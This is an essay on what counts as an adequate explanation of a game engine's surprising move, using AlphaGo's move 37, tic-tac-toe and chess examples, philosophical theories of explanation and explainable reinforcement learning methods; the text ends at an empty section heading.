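# What makes an explanation of an AI system's surprising move adequate: naming a reusable concept or showing the outcome

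## What is asked when a machine makes a surprising move

Programs that play chess and Go are now much stronger than any human player, and some of their moves surprise even experts. These programs, called engines, evaluate positions and usually search through possible continuations before they play. People explaining an engine's surprising move tend either to show what the move leads to or to name an idea behind it that a player could recognise and act on in another game. They disagree about whether showing the outcome is enough or whether an adequate explanation also needs the idea. Probably the best-known surprising move by an engine dates from March 2016.

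### Move 37

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In the second game, on 10 March, Lee had just placed a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a black stone diagonally next to Lee's and one line further in. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge but concedes the territory underneath. Players usually made this move from the fourth line, against a stone on the third, because making it from the fifth seemed to concede too much territory.

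When AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating live in English, thought somebody had relayed the move wrongly. He called P7 a "more normal" reply because it would have supported the black stones at the lower right, as *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (Regan, 2016) recorded the next day. Regan, a computer scientist, had himself first taken P10 for a beginner's move. Lee left his chair, and more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes passed before he replied. After the match, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Google's blog that the team's data put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. He gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which brought Lee his only win. The figure therefore measures how far a move departs from human habit, and Lee's move shows that human players sometimes depart from it too.

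Explanations came quickly, and most of them pointed to what followed. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the day of the game that the shoulder hit made sense of two other odd-looking black moves, the 15th and the 29th, and that AlphaGo even ended up with 10 points of territory there. Regan noted that Lee did not wall off the right side at once, as he might have, because he felt he had to defend further north; by the closing phase AlphaGo had pushed him back two whole rows. Yet Regan also held that the move did not win the game, since one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive: a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. So two people who explain the move by its outcome disagree about what the outcome was. Nor could the professionals settle it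 as they watched. Hassabis said, according to the American Go E-Journal, that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, at a time when the commentators could not tell who was ahead. (A later engine, KataGo, would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move, as AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports.)

### What an engine puts out

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 chose its moves. It had two main networks. The policy network took the board as input and gave a probability for every legal move. Its makers trained it to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from human games, and it was right 57% of the time on held-out positions. The value network took a position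 and gave a single number estimating who would win. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

A search then tests the candidates. It runs many simulations, each of which walks forward from the current position. At every position s along the way it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

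Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. It then uses that evaluation to update Q for every move on the path. The search rarely tries a move with a tiny P at first, but tries it more often if the positions that follow turn out well. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

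Regan reports, from an interview broadcast before the third game, that the initial human probability for move 37, at P10, was 0.0001. If the search began with that probability, the policy network gave the move almost no chance, and the search chose it anyway because the positions it led to kept getting good evaluations.

Chess engines work similarly. Stockfish 18, the strongest of them, uses a neural network to evaluate millions of positions per second and gives its score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a formula from the chess site Lichess, by which an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61%.

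In either game, the engine produces a move, a number and a main line, which is the sequence of best moves it predicts for both sides. Silver and colleagues illustrate one of AlphaGo's decisions, from an informal game against Fan Hui, using only winning percentages for the candidate moves, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the main line as numbered stones. Fan Hui did not play the reply that the main line predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred that reply to his own. A strong player can evidently learn something about a position from a main line.

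None of these is an idea, though. A probability measures how likely a human is to play the move, and a winning percentage rates the resulting position. The visit count records how much the search explored each move. The main line comes closest, but it lists moves without identifying which feature of the position made them work, so it doesn't show which other positions share that feature. Hassabis was careful on this point when he tweeted during the fourth game that AlphaGo had "thought" it was doing well after a mistake at move 79. He then explained, as WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports, that he meant only the output of the value network, which stood at about 70% and then fell sharply at move 87.

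The networks must have learned something general, since they can evaluate new positions. But that knowledge is spread over what Google's *AlphaGo*, an introduction for lay readers, describes as millions of neuron-like connections, and nobody can read it off them as a sentence. Press and Golubev point out that an engine's evaluation gives its preferred move but not the chess ideas behind it. The ideas in DeepMind's full commentary on the Lee match came from people. Three professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, did the analysis, with AlphaGo's assessments alongside, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016).

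### Why this move rather than that one

How to explain a surprising move depends on what the person asking "why?" wants to know. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He divides such a question into three parts: a topic (what happened), a contrast class (what might have happened instead), and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. His example, quoted in the chapter *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question is ambiguous until someone supplies the contrast, because "rather than throwing it away" calls for a different answer from "rather than eating something else".

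The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that occurred the fact and the one that did not the foil. In a 1990 passage quoted in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), he wrote that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller (2017) illustrates this requirement in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. "Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would also explain that.

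Redmond named a foil for Move 37, so the question is why AlphaGo played P10 rather than P7. Under Lipton's condition, a contrastive explanation has to cite something that is true of P10 and not of P7. AlphaGo does play whatever gives it the best chance of winning, but that would have been just as true had it played P7, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. Regan's remark that P10 had influence towards the centre and the north may meet the condition. Surprise generally makes a foil easier to find, because the expected move can serve as one. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, describes a similar theory of Hesslow's. On that theory, someone who explains a barn fire by a dropped cigarette is contrasting this barn with normal ones, in which nobody dropped a cigarette.

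Ruben doubted that explanation needs a contrast, and argued that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber held that some why-questions are about a plain fact, with no foil implied, and that an answer to those must lay out an unbroken causal chain. For an engine, that chain would be the whole record of the search and the networks' arithmetic, and no player could learn anything from it. Lipton observed that contrastive explanations are generally easier to find than complete ones, which is probably the best practical reason to prefer them here, whether or not explanation in general needs a contrast.

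Fixing the foil does not finish the job, however. "Why P10 rather than P7?" can still be any of three questions.

Someone may be asking why the move is good, which is the question Kierulf and Regan were answering. It is a question about Go, so anyone who understands the position can answer it, even without access to AlphaGo.

Somebody else may be asking why the system chose the move. The answer to that question lies in the program's probabilities, evaluations and visit counts, and it exists even when the move was bad. AlphaGo's 79th move in the fourth game was a mistake, so nobody can explain why it was good, but a true account of why AlphaGo played it would include the value network's mistaken 70% estimate. Press and Golubev deliberately keep the two questions separate. Their score measures how well an idea distinguishes favourable positions from unfavourable ones, and they add that it does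 not measure whether the idea reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

A player who wants to improve will ask when to play such a move again. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said, in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), that people had begun to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. To learn from this, a player would need to know which moves to rethink, and in which positions. Move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, "goes against all conventional teaching", according to a Google Arts & Culture page, but that teaching presumably had some merit. Knowing that the move worked once does not enable a player to judge when another fifth-line shoulder hit would be good.

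In van Fraassen's terms, all three have the same topic and contrast but different relevance relations. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he set no adequate limit on what that relation may be. Much of the disagreement about surprising moves can be read as a disagreement over which relation to choose.

### A case small enough to check

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to check completely by hand. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 by rows. On the first board, X holds 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and O is to move.

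```
First board        Second board

 X | 2 | 3          X | 2 | 3
 4 | O | 6          4 | O | X
 7 | 8 | X          7 | 8 | 9
```

Many players follow the rule of thumb "take a corner", but here it loses. If O takes 3, O threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7, so X has to block on 7. X then threatens to complete the left column with 4 and the bottom row with 8, and O can stop only one. The other free corner, 7, loses in the same way. The right move is an edge, such as 2, which draws.

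Lines of play alone can show why O should choose 2 rather than 3. After O takes 2, O threatens the middle column, so X must take 8. X then threatens the bottom row, so O must take 7. That gives O a threat on the diagonal, and X must take 3. X now threatens the right column, so O must take 6, and O then threatens the middle row, so X must take 4. The board is full and the game is a draw. Every move after 2 was forced, so this line and the losing line after 3 are enough to prove that 2 is better than 3 on this board.

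One can instead answer with a concept. A double threat is a move that creates two threats, only one of which the opponent can block. On the first board, X can make a double threat on two squares, corners 3 and 7. If O takes one of them, X has to block on the other, which makes the double threat. If O plays an edge, O also makes a threat, but X has to block it on the opposite edge, which gives X only a single threat that O can block.

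The second board also has two Xs, O in the centre and O to move. Here corner 3 is safe. X must again block on 7, but the block makes only one threat, at 4, and once O has stopped it the game is a draw with sensible play. The concept accounts for the difference, because X could make a double threat only at 3, where the top row meets the right column, and O now occupies that square. An edge move can lose on this board. If O plays 4, which draws on the first board, X takes 3 and threatens to win at both 2 and 9.

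So squares 3 and 4 change places between the boards, and a learner who saw the drawing line on the first board and concluded "play an edge" could lose on the second. A concept has to distinguish the two boards. "O holds the centre" can't do this because it is true of both. "X holds opposite corners" distinguishes them but doesn't explain why that matters or what to do on a third board. Asking where X could make a double threat, and where X's forced reply would land, gives the right answer on both boards and the reason for it. Press and Golubev include look-alike positions of this kind in their chess test to catch ideas that fit the examples by accident.

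On the concept-based account, an adequate explanation names a compact, reusable feature that identifies other situations calling for the same kind of move. On the outcome-based account, it is enough to show what the move leads to, compared with the alternatives. Many authors combine the two. Press and Golubev look for reusable concepts, but they find them by comparing continuations, and they exclude forced checkmates from their test because they consider the mating line itself the explanation. The double threat is also a mixed case, because a player grasps the concept only by following at least one line far enough to see that O cannot block on two squares at once.

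## The concept-based account: say which other situations call for the same move

In 2025 Caleb Biddulph, who had never played Go, asked for an explanation of move 37. After studying it, he wanted to be able to tell which of a series of superficially similar boards call for a move like move 37, point to the exact place for it, and explain his answer. He thought this might be too much to achieve in a short time. An easier test would add notes to the boards, for instance that one area is very important to control.

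Kierulf's explanation, that the stone made sense of two odd-looking earlier moves, would not help Biddulph much with other boards, which might not have those two stones. Knowing only that a fifth-line shoulder hit can be good would help a little, but a player would still often play it in the wrong place. A player who picked the right boards by feel would still fail the last part of the test.

The concept-based account takes something like this test as the standard for an adequate explanation. Biddulph is less strict. He would also have accepted "an extensive search finds this move to be best" as a pretty good explanation, as long as AlphaGo could plausibly have searched that much during the match.

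### What counts as a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) have a similar aim in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They want AI systems to teach people the principles behind their decisions, and they cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. They study AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, and define a concept as "a unit of knowledge".

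"Knowledge" here means information that somebody can use to solve a task. In their example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can use it to identify birds. This rules out true information about a position that nobody could use to choose a move, such as the fact that the stone on P10 was the 37th move of the game. "Unit" means that the concept is minimal, with the irrelevant information removed. This rules out a complete description of the board or the whole record of the search, which both contain whatever made the move good but don't separate it from everything else.

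Schut and colleagues check for the two properties by testing whether they can transfer a concept to another agent and so help it with a task. A concept that passes must be self-contained, so one that is useful only inside the system that learned it doesn't qualify. They also discard candidates that apply to only one chess position.

None of this requires a word for the concept. Schut and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations and teach it through example positions. They accept that communicating such knowledge may require new language, but they avoid the problem by relying on strong players' ability to generalise from patterns.

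Schut and colleagues expect a surprising move to have a concept behind it because they assume that a plan has an underlying reason, and that plans in similar contexts share intermediate goals, such as capturing a well-placed piece or controlling more of the board. But they allow that when two lines of play are about equally good, the program's choice between them may be arbitrary, in which case no concept explains it.

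### Why one line of play falls short

The case against relying on the main line can be set out in steps.

1. A move is good on a given board because of some features of that board. The rest make no difference.
2. A main line starts from one board, on which all the features are present together.
3. So a person who knows only the line cannot tell which features the move depends on.
4. Any other board lacks some of those features or has new ones. To judge whether the move works there, a person has to know which features matter.
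5. An adequate explanation enables its listener to make that judgement.
6. So a main line alone is not an adequate explanation.

The noughts-and-crosses boards of the previous section illustrate steps 2 to 4. A learner who sees the line in which O drew by playing on 2 might conclude "play next to an X" as easily as "play an edge". On the second board, where X holds 1 and 6, both rules allow the losing move on 4. The line doesn't distinguish either rule from the right one, which is to avoid any move that lets X safely make a double threat.

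A possible objection to step 3 is that a strong player can often tell from a line of play which features mattered. Fan Hui, for example, seems to have learned something from AlphaGo's main line. A defender of the concept-based account can reply that such a player supplies the concept himself, using the line only as evidence for it.

People are most likely to reject step 5, since it is a claim about what explanations are for. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo offers some support for it in *Learning By Thinking* (2017). She finds it puzzling that people spend so much effort explaining things that have already happened, and suggests that explaining gives them what they need to predict and act later. In one experiment, her group read children stories with a moral. Children usually draw a very concrete lesson from these, for example that certain dogs should be nice to three-legged dogs. The researchers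 stopped at points in the story to ask half of the children why something had happened, and the other half yes/no questions about the same events. The children who had to explain were much more likely to state the general moral, such as being kind to those who are different. The experiment therefore links explaining with generalising. But the children worked out their explanations themselves and got no feedback, so it doesn't show how much a listener gains when somebody else supplies the principle.

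### Few patterns, many conclusions

Philosophers have given two different reasons for thinking that explanation requires something general. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), describes a party trick in which someone winds a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that it looks knotted. The cord comes off easily if the victim starts with one unobvious twist, but without it people can struggle for hours. One could explain a particular failure by listing each pull and the tangle it produced. Kitcher thinks this leaves out what should be central, which is that the cord's topology lets it come free only through moves that meet a certain condition, so all other attempts must fail.

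The list of pulls, much like a main line, accurately records one attempt but would not help with the next. Kitcher leaves open, however, whether a theory of explanation should exclude such causal detail altogether.

On his account, explanations are derivations, and a derivation explains if it belongs to the set that best unifies what we believe. The best set yields as many conclusions as possible from as few argument patterns as possible. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a statement of which steps are premises and how the others follow. For example, geneticists used one of Mendel's patterns, with blanks for the names of gene variants and traits, to derive the expected distribution of traits in many pedigrees.

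The double threat gives a pattern of this kind:

- Square s is empty, and once X plays there O has no line that it can complete.
- Two lines through s each hold one other X and one empty square.
- If X plays on s, X threatens to complete both lines, and O can block only one.
- So X wins.

With s = 7, this explains why O loses by taking corner 3 on the first board. With s = 3, it explains why corner 7 loses there too, and why both 4 and 7 lose on the second board. Someone who relied on lines of play would need a separate line for each of these four results, and would have no reason to expect a fifth result.

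Kitcher also requires people to apply their patterns consistently. He thinks someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars but refuses the same derivation for Venus has incoherent views about explanation. A commentator who explains a surprising move by a concept, rather than only reciting the line, is therefore committed to what the concept implies about other boards, and other people can check whether those implications are correct.

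Kitcher also borrows an observation from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, that students often know the statements of a theory and still cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter. Kitcher says this is because they have not internalised the argument patterns. Biddulph's look-alike boards would be exercises of this sort.

### What if the board had been different?

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, defend a different theory, on which explanations show how one thing depends on another. The companion paper illustrates it with a plant. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, suppose that the plant's height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

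Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This is no law of nature. It fails, for instance, if somebody pours on most of the water on the last day of the growing season. But it still explains the height, provided that it gives roughly the right answer to the question of how tall the plant would have been with somewhat more or less water. Hitchcock and Woodward call these what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The explanation is a shallow one, and a theory of plant physiology that held under a wider range of changes would be deeper.

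This suits Go and chess quite well, since most useful rules in these games have exceptions. A rule with exceptions can still explain a move if it holds under some range of changes to the board, and some rules explain more deeply than others.

Hitchcock and Woodward disagree with Kitcher about the kind of generality that matters. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in creatures as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the first circuit apply to far more organisms. But if both sets of generalisations hold under exactly the same changes to the circuits, neither gives deeper explanations than the other. The generality that matters to Hitchcock and Woodward concerns how the system in question would behave if it were different.

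At first sight this is bad news for an account that judges an explanation by its use on other boards. But in a board game, another board is the same board with some pieces elsewhere. The second noughts-and-crosses board is the first with one X moved from 9 to 6. To ask whether corner 3 still loses there is to ask what would have happened if that X had stood on a different square. Biddulph's similar boards can therefore serve as what-if questions about the board on which AlphaGo played move 37. (Strictly, the goodness of a move depends on the position mathematically and not causally. Hitchcock and Woodward concentrate on causal explanation, but allow that a derivation which answers such questions may explain in a non-causal way.)

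Lines of play also answer a what-if question. Comparing the main line after P10 with the line after P7 shows what would have happened if AlphaGo had played the expected move. But the comparison varies only the move and keeps the board fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward make a similar complaint about the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. They object that each of his causal claims answers only one what-if question. By their standard, a comparison of lines probably does explain a move, though not very deeply. This conclusion is weaker than step 6 of the argument above, and I think it is easier to defend.

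### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means applying what one learned from an explanation to a case it did not include. Researchers have tested at least three abilities under that name, some more demanding than others.

One task is to recognise good results among other continuations of the same position. Press and Golubev take a chess position, have an engine play several continuations after the best move and after a weaker one, and show a language model some of the resulting boards. The model proposes motifs, which are features either present or absent on a board, and they check these on other boards reached from the same starting position. This check doesn't require anyone to choose a move, and a motif could pass it without being useful in another game.

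Another is to choose moves after other replies in the same position. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) give a player a verbal description of an engine's strategy for a puzzle and have the player use it to solve the puzzle. At each turn they consider up to three opposing replies and continue with the one the player handles worst. They use noughts and crosses to show why the main line is not enough. Their example player wins if possible, otherwise blocks, and otherwise prefers the centre, then corners, then sides. This player draws against an opponent who opens in the centre, but can lose to one who opens in a corner.

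Choosing a move is harder than recognising a good result, but here too every position comes from one puzzle. A player could get through that puzzle without learning any concept by following a strategy tree, which lists the engine's best moves and its answers to several possible replies by the opponent. Conversely, Cui and colleagues think concepts are often too abstract to give players a strategy they can carry out. For example, a player may understand what a fork is and still not find the right reply on move three.

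The remaining ability is to choose moves in new starting positions, and only this meets the full demand of the concept-based account. No collection of lines from the old position can provide this ability, because none of them includes the new position. Schut and colleagues test it by asking a second network, and later four grandmasters, to find moves in positions they have not seen before. Their test is easier than Biddulph's in one respect, because the concept applies in all of their concept positions and the learner doesn't have to notice where it fails to apply.

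### "It wins material"

A concept is easy to reuse if it is vague enough. "Winning material", for example, describes a great many good chess moves but explains very little about any particular one. Press and Golubev compared 100,000 positions that were favourable to the player to move with 100,000 unfavourable ones, and found that this player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the favourable positions and 5.5% of the unfavourable ones. Hardly any other motif separates good positions from bad so well.

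Kitcher can reply that he requires argument patterns to be stringent, meaning that their conditions must be hard to satisfy. A pattern with no conditions fits any argument, while one with the strictest possible conditions fits only a single argument. "It wins material" is close to the loose extreme and a main line is at the strict one, so a good concept has to lie between them. Kitcher does not offer a general measure of stringency or a rule for weighing it against the number of conclusions, so his theory won't settle close cases.

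Press and Golubev have a more practical answer. They rank the motifs for a given move by the product

Δ(f) × fit(f).

Δ(f) is the difference between the two percentages, which is 0.56 for a lead in material. The value of fit(f) is the lower of two rates: how often the motif is true on boards that follow the best move, and how often it is false on boards that follow the alternative. Motifs are ranked by the product of Δ(f) and fit(f). Suppose a lead in material has a fit of only 0.1 for some quiet move, because material usually stays level. Its product is 0.056, so it would rank below a motif about an exposed king with a Δ of 0.1 and a fit of 0.9, whose product is 0.09. This scoring is close to Lipton's condition for a contrastive explanation.

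The ranking does not help if the best move wins material and the alternative doesn't. "It wins material" then fits perfectly, but a player who hears it still can't find such moves. In a similar case Kitcher discusses, people learn very little about why a piece of copper expanded when heated from being told that all copper does. He suggests that they often wanted to know why the regularity holds. A chess player likewise wants to know what feature of a position lets a move win material, such as a knight being able to attack the king and an undefended rook at once.

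Defenders of the concept-based account can therefore answer the objection by also requiring a cue that is visible before the move. The motifs in Press and Golubev's test need not provide one. They are features of later boards, so they give a player something to aim for without showing when it is achievable. Biddulph's test does require a cue, because he would have to pick out the boards and place the stone before seeing what follows.

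### Right about the boards, wrong about the reason

A concept can also sort boards correctly without explaining anything. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true on the boards that follow the best move and false on those that follow the alternative, but it does little to explain why one side stands better. They reveal this flaw with boards on which the players follow a good continuation for a while, until the side with the advantage makes a weaker move and loses the advantage, even though the pawn is still on d6.

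So more varied boards will catch a feature that fits by accident, but not one that fits every time. In a well-known philosophical example, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves, so no experiment will turn up an exception, but the spell does not explain why the salt dissolved. A player with a concept like this could pass every part of Biddulph's test except the last, where he has to explain his answer. The test cannot settle what counts as success there, because it relies on the idea of explaining without defining it.

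Kitcher says that in such cases the bad explanation belongs to a less unified set than its rival. If salt dissolves with or without a spell, a single pattern can cover both cases. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992, online 2022) argues that unifying power cannot account for the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the length does not explain the height, even though we can calculate either from the other. Hitchcock and Woodward object that if only the most unified explanation counts, Galileo's law of falling bodies explains nothing now that we have Newton's. If less unified explanations also count, they add, it is unclear why the spell does not explain to some degree why the salt dissolves.

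Hitchcock and Woodward's own theory handles the salt example more simply, because the salt still dissolves when the spell is left out. A chess player can test a pawn on d6 the same way, by removing it and running the engine again. If the best move is still the best, the pawn was not the reason for it. But Hitchcock and Woodward want a change that affects the outcome only through the feature under test, and removing a pawn also opens lines and leaves squares unguarded. The test is easier to apply in noughts and crosses. When one X moves from 9 to 6, X's double threat on 7 disappears and corner 3 becomes safe. A defender of the concept-based account has good reason to require both that the concept pick out the right boards and that the move stop working when the feature it names is gone.

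## The outcome-based account: show what the move leads to

On the outcome-based account, the reason a move is good is a line of play that covers every reply and runs to the end of the game, and a concept is at most a handy summary of that line. An explanation that cites a feature of the position can mistake a coincidence for a reason. For example, a pawn can be on d6 every time a move works and have nothing to do with why it works. A complete line avoids this error because it shows the move working.

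The argument rests on what makes a move good in games like chess, Go and noughts and crosses. These are games of perfect information, which means that both players see the whole position. Nothing in them happens by chance either. Let the value v of a finished game be 1 if the player has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of any unfinished position s then follows from the positions s′ that are one move away:

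v(s) = the highest v(s′), if it is the player's turn,

v(s) = the lowest v(s′), if it is the opponent's turn.

This is the minimax rule, under which a move is exactly as good as the position it leads to. Features of the current board, such as an exposed king, matter only through the continuations they allow or rule out. Press and Golubev grant this although they are looking for reusable motifs. They point out that a player with extra material may still lose if the opponent can force checkmate, so nobody can judge a move from the current board alone.

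A defender of this account can accept most of the previous section's argument against the main line. Someone who knows only that line may well be unable to identify other boards where the same move would be good. But the question was why the move is good on this board, and the continuations from this board are enough to answer that.

### When the line leaves nothing to add

The account is most convincing when one side can force checkmate. Suppose Black's king is on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4, and the diagonal from the queen to g8 is clear. The other pieces are too far away to matter.

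White plays the queen to g8, next to the king, and gives check. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards that square, so Black's only legal move is to take the queen with the rook. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black can't capture it and the king's own rook and pawns occupy all three squares around the king.

Giving away the queen looks like a blunder to a beginner, or to anyone who only counts material. Three moves are enough to explain it. Anyone who knows the rules and follows those moves has a complete proof that the queen move wins, and no further fact about this board would improve the proof. Press and Golubev leave forced mates out of their test for this reason. Chess players call the pattern a smothered mate, and the name helps them find it in other games, but a player can understand why White won this game without knowing the name.

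Most surprising moves don't begin a forced line. A proof that a move wins needs one good answer to every possible reply by the opponent, and in the middle of a game of Go there are soon too many replies to check. A main line from such a position stops before the game ends, at a board that the engine evaluates with a number. Someone who asks why that board is good can get either more moves and another number, or a description. So outside forced lines, an explanation by outcome has to select something about the future to report.

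### The end and the belief

Philosophers have long explained human action in a similar way. Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" holds that a person's reason for an act consists of a desire, or some other attitude in favour of an end, and a belief that the act serves that end. Davidson called this pair a primary reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn the light on.

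Davidson was writing about people, but the same structure can be used for a Go program, whether or not it has beliefs and desires. The goal is to win, and the program's estimates of what each move leads to take the place of the belief. Since the goal is the same for every move, only the estimates can explain why AlphaGo played P10 rather than P7.

In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) accepts that laws are not essential to explaining an act by its reasons, though causes often are. He thought that some strict law must connect the events under another description, but that nobody has to know this law to give the reason. If he is right, one can explain an act without knowing when people generally do such things. This bears on the dispute with the concept-based account, because Kitcher's demand for a pattern that covers many cases would then not carry over to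 actions. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks that Davidson's answer has caused confusion and offers a different account, but she too wants to preserve the role of the agent's own reasons.

The other part limits which outcomes count. To explain why a program chose a move, one needs the outcomes it predicted when it moved. The man who turned on the light also alerted a prowler in the bushes by the same movement, but he didn't do that intentionally, because he didn't know the prowler was there. The outcome Hassabis cited to explain move 37 may be similar. He said that the stone stood where AlphaGo needed it a hundred or so moves later. Unless the search predicted that use of the stone, his explanation helps to show why the move turned out well but not why AlphaGo chose it.

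### Comparing two simulated futures

Researchers have tried to extract expected outcomes from programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a program has a policy, a rule for picking an action in each state. Many programs also learn action values. The action value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the program will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less.

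*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method with five steps. Its example is a grid that a program must cross from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest.

1. A user asks a question with a foil, such as why the program goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.
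2. The method turns the foil into a complete rival policy by adding a bonus to the learned action values: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Here Q_t is what the program learned, and the bonus Q_I is just large enough to make the user's actions come out on top. It fades with distance from the current state, so the rival policy gradually returns to what the program would normally do.
3. A model of the environment simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps and follows the likeliest transition each time.
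4. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms that a user will understand, such as being next to the monster or in a trap.
5. The explanation lists the consequences that occur on the program's own path and not on the rival one.

The second step is meant to make the comparison between the surprising move and the expected one, P7, fair. The comparison would be unfair if bad moves followed P7, so AlphaGo should be made to play P7 once and then allowed to choose its own moves.

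Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for the grid, then asked which of each pair helped them most to understand the program's behaviour and what had guided their choice. Participants favoured explanations of the whole strategy over those of a single action, and ample information over little. This is only weak evidence against short explanations of single moves. As van der Waa and colleagues note, the best next action on this grid was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also recorded only preferences, without testing whether participants could predict the program's behaviour any better.

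A more serious limitation is that the method follows only the likeliest path. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that this can miss much of what may happen when the environment is uncertain. In chess and Go the uncertainty comes from the opponent. A move may be good because it meets three different replies, and a single path contains one of them. (A strategy tree would include the others.)

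### Splitting the score into kinds of reward

Another approach leaves the future path alone and takes the action value apart. If a racing program swerves, its action values show that it rated swerving highest, but they don't show whether it was trying to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore have the program learn a separate action value Q_c for each type of reward c. The separate values add up to the overall one. To explain why the program prefers action a₁ to a₂, they subtract type by type:

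Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Take a program that is landing a spacecraft and fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. With invented numbers, the differences might look like this:

| Reward type | Firing minus doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Lower speed | +5 |
| Distance to the landing pad | +4 |
| Avoiding a crash | +1 |
| Staying upright | −1 |
| Fuel | −6 |

The total is +3, so the program fires. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Speed and distance are enough, since together they come to 9 and the disadvantages come to 7. They then look for the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of these advantages necessary. Fuel use alone is enough, because without distance only the 5 points for speed would remain, which is less than the 6 points lost to fuel use. The short explanation is that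 lower speed and a better distance to the pad outweigh fuel use.

Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that their real landing program chose its moves near the pad mainly by speed and distance, even though avoiding a crash should have mattered most there. The rewards for speed and distance were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing had hardly any influence.

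The method can also explain a bad choice. In a small grid with gold and treasure, a program trained by an older technique stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it predicted it would also collect some gold if it didn't take the treasure yet. This prediction was wrong because the training had estimated the value of each type of reward as if the program would afterwards pursue only that type. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every Q_c with the action that is best overall, and prove that the values then converge to the correct ones when stored in a table.

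However, reward decomposition explains little about move 37. A game that rewards only the final result has a single type of reward, so the table above would have only one row, the difference in the chance of winning. One could add rewards for territory or captured pieces, but the program would then no longer be trained only to win. The landing program shows how easily added rewards can dominate a program's behavior.

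### A map of expected states

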